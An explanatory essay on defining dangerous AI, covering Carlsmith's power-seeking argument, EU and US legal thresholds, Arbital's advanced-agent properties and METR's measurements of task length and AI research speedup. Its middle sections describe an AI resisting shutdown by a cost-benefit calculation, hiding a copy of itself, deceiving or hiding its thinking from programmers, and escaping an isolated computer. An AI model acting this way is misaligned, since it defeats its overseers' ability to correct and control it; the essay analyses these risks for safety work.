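Carlsmith's standard case of planning is a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, qualifies because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. A thermostat doesn't qualify, and neither does a forest fire, even though it spreads quite reliably. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either if it only produces the text, because it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions. But a system that only answers questions can qualify if it chooses its answers to bring about some outcome. The test is whether treating the system as a planner predicts its behaviour well, so he doesn't have to settle whether it "really" plans.

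AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith's rough test is whether a system could predict, about as accurately as a person, what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. The system must also use that knowledge when it plans, so a chatbot could write a good essay on the uses of power and still fail this second requirement.

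APS systems and advanced agents overlap, but neither group contains the other. A persuasive AI that planned well might be an APS system and still have no prospect of affecting the next billion years. An AI agent that designed nanotechnology might be able to cause a pivotal event but not be an APS system because it didn't understand what power was. Carlsmith mentions protein classification as a task that doesn't seem to require agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level AI had reached when he wrote.

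### Five more premises

An APS system isn't dangerous by definition. Carlsmith's first premise is only that people will be able to build such systems, and his other five are about what happens next. The full argument is about what will happen by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
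2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and with serious effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
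6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

If APS systems become feasible before 2070, as the first premise states, Carlsmith's original 2021 figures imply about an 8% chance of this kind of catastrophe by that date. Most of the argument concerns what people do with such systems and what objectives the systems have.

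The second premise could fail because companies might be able to automate most valuable work with specialised programs that don't plan or understand power, which would also avoid some risk. Carlsmith still thought planning and strategic awareness would probably be useful for many tasks. They might also be the easiest way to get other abilities with the available training methods, or appear as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated.

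Carlsmith gave only 40% to the third premise, although he expected it to be very difficult to build a *fully* aligned APS system. The premise compares the difficulty of building a system that avoids unintended power-seeking in the situations it will actually meet with the difficulty of building a misaligned system that developers still find attractive enough to use. The first task is easier than full alignment, partly because developers can limit those situations and the system's abilities. A misaligned system might attract developers by pretending to be aligned, but Carlsmith considered this a fairly specific behaviour and expected people to be looking for it. However, a developer might knowingly use a risky system because it was very profitable or a competitor was about to release one.

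The fourth and fifth premises are separate because a disaster can be enormous without being permanent. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion in damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. An AI that wanted to go further might need secrecy, money, computing power, factories or human helpers, and people would be trying to stop it with the help of other AI systems. Smaller failures could also prompt recalls, new laws or international bans. But Carlsmith doubts that warnings would always be enough, and cites climate change as a discouraging precedent.

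Hardly any of the remaining doubt is about the sixth premise. Some people expect sufficiently intelligent minds to discover the right values and act on them, in which case losing control might not be so bad. Carlsmith doesn't think this is a good reason for optimism. He accepts that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, particularly if they are conscious, but thinks people should make that choice deliberately.

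Relying heavily on the 5% would be a mistake. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worried that dividing an argument into many premises can make the conclusion look too unlikely, since people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he condensed the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only somewhat reassuring, because he already knew the first answer. The estimate also omits catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, such as a catastrophe caused by a system that isn't APS, so it is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

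The argument is still useful because it separates disagreements that a single definition would hide. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy and someone who thinks governments will respond well to early disasters may both reject the conclusion, but only the first has a reason to reject premise 3. Carlsmith's later, more detailed analysis of why an AI might try to seize power belongs with the discussion of goals and incentives.

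### How European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in it if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, so the threshold is ten trillion trillion steps.

Defining powerful AI by the amount of computing used to train it has the great advantage that a developer can estimate the number before training begins. But that number doesn't measure what the model can do. An efficient developer might produce a model with dangerous abilities while staying below the threshold, and a mediocre model might exceed it because its developer used computing wastefully.

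Under the Act's underlying definition, systemic risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model can therefore stop meeting this definition without changing, because others overtake it. The computing threshold stays the same, so it covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the obligations for models with systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said that the threshold might have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but warned that this could soon change.

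The Code goes much further than counting operations. In July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out three lists of possible sources of risk. Providers who sign the Code agree to consider them when they identify the risks from a model:

- **Capabilities**, which cover what a model can do. The main entries are offensive cyber skills; help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation and deception; working autonomously; long-term planning; reasoning about itself, including knowing when someone is testing it; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; using tools; and controlling physical systems.
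- **Propensities**, which cover what a model tends to do. They include misalignment with human intent or values, a tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, "hallucination" (making things up), discriminatory bias, unreliability, lawlessness, power-seeking, harmful resistance to having its goals changed, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems.
- **Affordances and other sources**, which cover a model's opportunities and surroundings. They include access to tools, computing power and critical infrastructure; the level of human oversight; how the provider releases the model; the number of users; how easily someone could steal the model or remove its guardrails; its transparency; its interactions with other AI systems; and whether attackers have an advantage over defenders.

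The capabilities are mostly participation properties, and the propensities are mostly outcome properties. The third list partly answers the objection that an AI's power depends on its surroundings, because it includes them in the assessment. A model with access to a power grid can present very different risks from an identical model confined to a chat window.

Samwald and colleagues also address how safeguards can hide what a model could do. In the Code, "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. Providers must fully assess a model before putting it on the market, run lighter tests during development, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk reached so far. These requirements are closer to Arbital's advice to solve a problem before an AI acquires the relevant ability, but the full assessment could still come too late if a model is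 dangerous inside the company building it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess four risks: weapons of the kinds just mentioned, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Providers should also consider other risks, including discrimination and damage to public health, which are serious but far from pivotal. Under the Code, irreversibility contributes to a systemic risk but is not essential to one.

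Companies don't have to sign the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show compliance with the Act in other ways. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later.

### Deaths, dollars and OpenAI's critical level

American states have defined the harm they want to prevent. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the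 control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its similar definition of "critical harm" required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

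These thresholds are tiny compared with the scale of a pivotal event. Carlsmith's fourth premise involves a thousand times as much damage as California's law requires, and he still thought it more likely than not that humanity would avoid permanent disempowerment after that. Hurricane Katrina, at his figure of $160 billion, did 160 times as much damage as the law requires. The low threshold is reasonable for a law, since a state has good reason to prevent the deaths of 51 people regardless of how they would affect the world a billion years later. But "catastrophic" in these laws covers much smaller events than "catastrophe" does in alignment theory.

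AI companies mostly set thresholds for abilities. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each kind of dangerous ability it tracks. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and no human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical level.

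In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The designation describes what Astra can do, whatever its values. It is good evidence of a participation property, because an AI that can break into well-defended systems might use that access to obtain money, computing power or control of infrastructure. But it doesn't establish that Astra could cause a pivotal event, because that would also depend on its other abilities and on how well people could respond.

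Astra also comes close to meeting Carlsmith's definition. Hacking is one of his examples of a powerful skill, and a model that turns a broad goal into a cyberattack is planning in his sense. It is harder to establish whether Astra bases its plans on an accurate understanding of power. Even if it does, Astra would only be the kind of system that premise 1 is about.

The table applies each definition to Astra and to the protein-design engine. All the entries are judgements except OpenAI's designation of Astra. The entries for the engine assume that it works as well as Arbital describes but has no general knowledge or plans of its own.

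| Definition | What it measures | Can anyone check it in advance? | Does it include goals or oversight? | Protein-design engine | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced agent (Arbital) | Cognitive capacity to cause a pivotal event | Only indirectly, from abilities | No | Powerful enough, but perhaps not an agent | Unsettled |
| AGI (Goertzel, 2007; Arbital) | Breadth of learning | Partly, with tests on new subjects | No | No | Disputed |
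| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 2014; Arbital) | Performance against humans in all or nearly all fields | Partly, since one clear failure rules it out | No | No | Very probably not |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky, 2016) | Effects on the scale of the industrial revolution | No, only forecast | No | Yes, if its designs transform the world | Not so far |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom, 2014) | Power compared with all rivals | Hardly, as it depends on how rivals respond | No | Might give one to its users | No sign of one |
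| APS system (Carlsmith, 2021) | Powerful skills, planning and understanding of power | Partly | Must have objectives, but they can be good or bad | No | Arguably |
| EU systemic-risk model | Training computation, as a sign of leading capabilities | Yes, for computation | Not in the threshold, but the Code covers both | No, because it isn't general-purpose | Almost certainly |
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Partly, by assessing risks | Yes, oversight and evasion of control | Outside the law, because it isn't a general model | Probably covered as a frontier model |
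| Critical cyber level (OpenAI, 2025) | Ability to attack well-defended systems | Yes, with tests before release | No goals, but the model must work without human help | No | Yes, by OpenAI's designation |

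## Abilities that let an agent take part in a pivotal event

OpenAI's designation of Astra concerns one dangerous ability, but taking part in a pivotal event would probably require several. Arbital lists the main candidates and the safety problems they bring. The list is based on a rule from Arbital's *Distinguish which advanced-agent properties lead to the foreseeable difficulty* that anyone who predicts dangerous behaviour from an AI should name the ability that would produce it. A critic can then check whether a particular AI has that ability, and whether the ability leads to the behaviour, without deciding whether AI in general is dangerous.

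### Planning across many domains

The most basic of these abilities is consequentialism. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* divides it into predicting what each action would lead to and preferring some results to others. Because predictions are uncertain, the agent also needs some measure of how much better one result is than another. If it knows only that it prefers A to B and B to C, it can't choose between a certain B and a coin toss between A and C.

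A common way to plan is to work backwards from the desired result. The agent finds an event that would cause that result, then something that would cause that event, and so on until it reaches an action it can take now. Narrow programs can plan too. As *Consequentialist cognition* points out, a chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist about chess, because it picks moves by their expected results.

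Planning is much more powerful when it can combine knowledge from different fields. One example on Arbital is an AI on an isolated computer that gets onto the internet by accessing its own memory in a pattern that imitates a mobile phone signal. To find this plan, the AI has to connect facts about memory chips, radio and phone networks. It also has to know that the internet contains computing power it could use, and people who would try to stop it if they noticed. A chess program could plan far better than any human and still never find this plan, because it only considers moves on the board.

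Forbidding a bad plan does not remove the agent's reason for making it. Suppose the developers of the calendar program, which hid a copy of itself in a backup folder, block access to that folder. If the program still predicts that a copy would help it finish its work, it will look for the next best place to put one. Arbital calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. It gets worse as the agent's range of options grows, because the developers have to anticipate more bad plans and are more likely to miss one that the agent can find.

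Suppose an agent models P(*Y*|*X*), the probability of a result *Y* if it takes action *X*, and selects an *X* that makes *Y* likely. According to Arbital, this agent has what it needs to use any strategy for *Y* within the range of actions it can search. The whole system needn't work this way, because a process inside it could be doing the selecting. Arbital compares this to natural selection, which has no plans but acted on DNA until it produced humans, who make plans.

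### The off-switch, step by step

An AI that plans well still has no reason to care about its off-switch until it knows certain things about itself. Consider an agent whose only goal is to get 10,000 invoices sorted. Being switched off becomes an obstacle when the agent believes the following:

1. It is a program running on a computer.
2. If the computer is off, the program can't act.
3. Fewer invoices will get sorted if it can't act.
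4. Somebody might switch the computer off.
5. Something it could do would make this less likely.

The agent also has to use these beliefs when it chooses what to do. It can then compare the cost of protecting itself with the benefit, and protecting itself is worthwhile if

*p* × (*V*on − *V*off) > *c*

Here *p* is how much the action reduces the chance of shutdown, *V*on and *V*off are the numbers of invoices that will get sorted if the agent keeps running and if it doesn't, and *c* is the number the agent could have sorted in the time the action takes. If a technician has a 10% chance of switching the agent off before it starts, and nobody else would do the work, then removing that chance raises the expected number of sorted invoices by 1,000. The agent would gain by doing so if it took only as long as sorting 20 invoices. This calculation doesn't assume that the agent fears death or values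 survival for its own sake.

The chain requires every part. A chess program has the planning but none of the beliefs. A chatbot might recite all five beliefs and still be no harder to switch off, because it doesn't use them to choose its actions. An agent that expects a colleague to sort the invoices just as well has no reason to keep running, since *V*on and *V*off are equal. Researchers have tried to design goals that make the two equal on purpose, a topic covered under correction and shutdown.

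Most of the beliefs in the chain are part of strategic awareness. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* predicts a further problem once the agent also understands that its programmers have beliefs and goals. The agent might then look for ways to make them decide not to shut it down, or to keep them from learning anything that would make them want to. For example, it might behave well while they are watching, whereas an agent that knows only about its hardware might guard its off switch.

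Strategic awareness helps an agent take part in pivotal events and also affects their outcome. An agent that knows it runs on computers, and that the internet connects to many more of them, can look for ways to get more computing power. The same knowledge can give the agent a reason to resist or deceive the people who might correct it. But this knowledge can also help those people, since an agent that wanted them to be able to correct it would need to know about its off-switch to warn them that the switch was broken.

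An agent could acquire this awareness because its programmers taught it the facts, because it was general enough to learn them, or because it could improve itself enough to become that general. Arbital argues that solutions should be ready before then, because the developers' first line of defence is an AI that isn't looking for ways around their safeguards. Language models already pick up the relevant facts from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about computers, programmers and AI, without anyone setting out to teach them. Arbital's statement that current algorithms seem nowhere near being able to reason about the big picture, even if somebody tried to explain it to them, is therefore out of date. It is still uncertain how far language models use those facts to choose their actions.

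### Learning and modelling minds

General learning ability is a safety problem because an AI that has it can gain the other abilities on the list without anyone planning it. For example, developers might thoroughly test an AI as a coding assistant, but it might later learn how security teams detect intruders. Arbital uses the term "context disaster" for cases where an AI that was safe under the conditions its developers checked becomes unsafe when its abilities or options change.

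An AI that can model human minds poses different problems depending on how good its model is. A crude model, which treats programmers only as agents with beliefs and goals, is enough for the AI to predict that they may get in its way and to hide things from them. It might even disguise its thinking from people who inspect its internal workings, which Arbital calls "cognitive steganography". With a realistic model of human psychology, an AI could also guess which results its operators want and produce them, or persuade strangers to give it money, equipment or access.

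A very detailed model of a person might itself be conscious. An AI that ran many such models to predict what people would do, and then deleted them, could be harming minds inside its own computer. Arbital's term for this is "mindcrime".

One response is to build what Arbital calls a "behaviorist" AI, whose ability to model minds is deliberately limited. Such an AI would be worse at manipulating people, but presumably also worse at understanding what they wanted from it. The limit would therefore suit an AI that designs turbines better than one that negotiates contracts, which needs to understand the people it deals with.

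### Decisive technology and rapid gains

The protein-design engine has already illustrated mastery of one decisive technology, nanotechnology. Arbital also mentions strong mastery of biology, and ordinary factories that build more factories, which could be pivotal if their owner had enough of a head start. These technologies would greatly increase what an agent could do and remove one of the main limits on a misaligned AI, its dependence on people to run power stations and make computer chips.

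An AI could also gain new abilities by improving itself, either by rewriting its own code or by doing the research that leads to its successor. Arbital treats self-improvement as separate from general learning, because nobody knows whether an AI would have to be generally intelligent before it could improve itself. A program that was extremely good at designing AI but knew nothing about the rest of the world might make itself generally intelligent.

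The outcome of self-improvement depends heavily on how much further improvement each improvement brings. Suppose a gain of size *x* makes the AI better at AI research, which leads to a further gain of *kx*, then *k*²*x*, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the gains add up to *x*/(1 − *k*), so with a *k* of 0.5 the total is twice the original gain. If *k* is greater than 1, each gain is larger than the last, and the process continues until something stops it. Arbital calls this an "intelligence explosion" if it lasts for a while. The model leaves out time, so a process with *k* above 1 could still be slow if each round took ten years.

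An AI's abilities could grow quickly even without self-improvement. Its developers might find much better algorithms or give it far more hardware, or the AI might break into other people's computers and use them. Arbital also describes a "hardware overhang", in which developers run an inefficient AI on a huge amount of hardware and someone later finds a way to use that hardware more efficiently. If an AI needs 10,000 processors and a new algorithm cuts this to 100, the developers can run a hundred copies on the same hardware. An AI whose developers have limited its abilities could make a similar jump if those limits failed.

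How quickly an AI gains abilities matters for safety because rapid gains might cause several problems to arrive together. If an AI took ten years to go from knowing about its off-switch to manipulating its programmers, people could study the first problem before they faced the second. If it took a weekend, methods tested beforehand would have to work on an AI with several new abilities.

### Thresholds relative to people

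Arbital classes rapid capability gain as a relative property because whether a gain counts as rapid depends on how fast people can respond to it. Strategic awareness is absolute because its threshold doesn't depend on how clever people are. Modelling minds is in both groups. Any AI that models its programmers as agents might see a reason to deceive them, but whether it would succeed depends partly on how good they are at detecting deception.

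Efficiency is also relative. An agent is efficient relative to people if they can't predict its mistakes or find better strategies for it. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. An efficient AI might get the number wrong, but people couldn't predict that its estimate would be, say, 10% too high, because any reasoning that revealed the error would also be available to the AI. The prices of heavily traded shares are roughly efficient in this sense. They are often wrong, but people who think they can reliably predict 10% changes over the next month are nearly always mistaken.

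A modern chess program is efficient in its choice of strategy, at least compared with an ordinary player. If it makes a strange move, the player should conclude that the move is good, not that the program is biased towards moving pawns. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* recommends imagining an efficient paperclip maximiser as a machine that always outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips, rather than as a mind with habits and blind spots. It adds that this picture is a poor guide to how much such an AI could accomplish.

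Companies fall well short of this standard. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whose appointment investors had long considered a mistake.

An agent is "cognitively uncontainable" when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, usually because it is smarter than they are. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it won't knock the board over.

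An agent can surprise people without being smarter than them. It might search some options that humans have trouble with, yet be less competent overall. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Even a simple game can become unpredictable if the player can act outside it. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a competent human within the game, but with internet access it could win by paying a bystander $20,000 to punch the human in the face.

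Strong uncontainability involves strategies that people wouldn't recognise as good even if they saw them, like an air conditioner blueprint shown to someone in the 11th century. *Strong uncontainability* gives arguments for and against expecting such strategies. Human psychology is complicated and people keep discovering surprising ways to exploit it, so there are probably many more. It would also be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter. On the other hand, people know the rules of chemistry very precisely, and those rules make some things impossible for even the cleverest agent. This suggests that a developer should worry more about an AI that talks to people all day than about one that only works on well-understood chemical reactions, provided the second really is confined to chemistry.

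### Extremely powerful agents or uneven ones?

A commenter on Arbital complained that Yudkowsky seemed to switch between worrying about extremely powerful AI and placing most of the difficulty at intermediate levels, where AI systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter also noticed that Yudkowsky often described a problem as hard precisely because the AI was not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour. The commenter doubted most of Yudkowsky's specific views about which tasks would be easy for AI, and wanted control methods that work across a wide range of abilities.

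A commenter on Arbital's page on efficiency argued that nothing special happens to the safety problem, or to an AI's economic value, when the AI becomes smarter than people in every way. The commenter thought the only fundamental change is in how hard it is for humans to do anything useful, and that assuming such an AI can even make the safety problem easier. The person who replied conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the argument needs, but said that we should expect it from an AI with enough cognitive power, and that it is a quick answer to people who assume a very powerful AI will make an obvious mistake.

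The complaint about switching between kinds of agent seems largely correct. Arbital's off-switch example requires only a planner with some knowledge of itself. Its example of an AI that defeats the world's armed forces, given a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start, requires something close to a superintelligence. The examples are consistent because the list has separate thresholds, and an AI could cross one long before the other. But the two kinds of agent call for different precautions, so a reader who isn't told which one an argument concerns can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

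Suppose developers rely on their AI to predict whether people would approve of a plan. An efficient AI would predict this well but might not care. An uneven AI might be superb at engineering but poor at predicting approval, so it could do terrible damage while trying to help. Sealing an AI in a box has the opposite weakness, since the box might hold an uneven AI that doesn't understand its guards but fail against one that can persuade them to let it out. The commenter's demand for methods that work across the range of abilities is therefore reasonable, but much harder to meet than a demand for a method that works at one level.

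### How long a task can AI systems complete?

The systems of 2026 fit the intermediate picture well. The best-known measure of their ability to carry out long plans comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long human experts take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

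METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the results for cheating. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

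The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task much faster. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work because they are self-contained and a computer can mark the answers. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

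By the spring of 2026, the test had too few long tasks to measure the best systems reliably. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% beyond nearly all the data, and small changes in the method can move that point a long way. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

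*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results that METR released in November 2026 from its evaluations of public models. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year, to ten working weeks. This is a second-hand account of the results, and nobody knows whether the rate will last.

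Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its researchers score them. The researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers can train a model by trial and error on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer, but have much more trouble training it this way to choose a research direction, where success may take months to recognise.

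In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because machines can mark them, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter time horizons on real work. He also says the gap is widening. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* forecast predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released equally detailed figures.

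Both measurements could be accurate, because a system might complete a week-long programming exercise and still fail at a two-hour job that depends on unwritten knowledge of a company. Which matters more depends on how the pivotal event would happen. Breaking into a computer is a tidy task in Naam's sense, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. It is also the area in which OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical level. An AI that planned to gain power over several years, while governments and rival companies responded, would have to make many judgements that nobody could check quickly. METR's trend is therefore better evidence of an AI's skill at particular means of gaining power, such as hacking, than of its skill as a strategist.

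### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Evidence about self-improvement is harder to get, because most of the relevant work happens inside a few companies. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private figures.

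Anthropic's published estimates were lower but rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi's commentary on METR's findings, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 from a later one for Haiku 5.5. These figures are evidence against a doubling, although the Opus figure was only a lower bound.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny (2026), in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, describes how METR carried it out. For eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment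 but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main evidence is an index that combines results from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because the index understated the abilities of the company's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were close to 1.3 or 3.

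The result also depends on which models the calculation includes. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, notes that METR had access to results for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi says that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. Including the unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer, but outsiders can't check their results.

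Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions are additive, a doubling of the pace would mean that AI added about 80% of the old pace and everything else added about 20%. Infobae (2026), in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, stresses how uncertain the 80% is, and adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it has the same bias as the time horizons.

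Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those who used its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered the polls with little thought, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

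Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this decision in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was behind the speedup would help others go faster too. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and nobody outside can tell whether another expert would have read it differently.

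The finding has consequences under Anthropic's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

None of this amounts to full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use AI mostly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A doubled pace doesn't establish this, because it is compatible with a *k* well below 1. If AI doubled the speed of research and then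 provided no further speedup, progress would be steady at the new speed. An intelligence explosion requires the speed to keep rising as the models improve.

METR looked for obstacles that might prevent this, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms. It saw no evidence of a major one in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

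## The agent's goals and its incentives to seize power

Alignment theorists usually treat an agent's goals as its most important outcome property because goals mostly determine how the agent uses its abilities. If two AIs can both break into computers, plan years ahead and improve themselves, one might use these abilities to cure diseases and the other to get rid of people. Extra ability makes an AI more useful if its goals are good and more dangerous if they are bad. Other outcome properties, such as whether an AI accepts correction, matter largely because its developers might get the goals wrong.

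*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that very intelligent agents won't necessarily have good goals, and that bad goals will often give an agent a reason to harm people. Its orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake, can go with any level of intelligence. Its instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

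### Can a brilliant AI have a pointless goal?

By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. His argument for orthogonality is short:

1. An agent that is intelligent in this sense is good at searching for effective plans.
2. An agent can search for effective plans in the service of any goal, including counting grains of sand or calculating digits of pi for ever.
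3. So more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

Some people object to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis because they think a highly intelligent mind would discover moral truths and start acting on them. Bostrom could answer with the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it. It might even be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires.

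An agent that ignored moral truths might not count as fully rational. Bostrom leaves that open and borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. This may well be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. How well an AI plans matters for predicting what it will do, whether or not it counts as rational.

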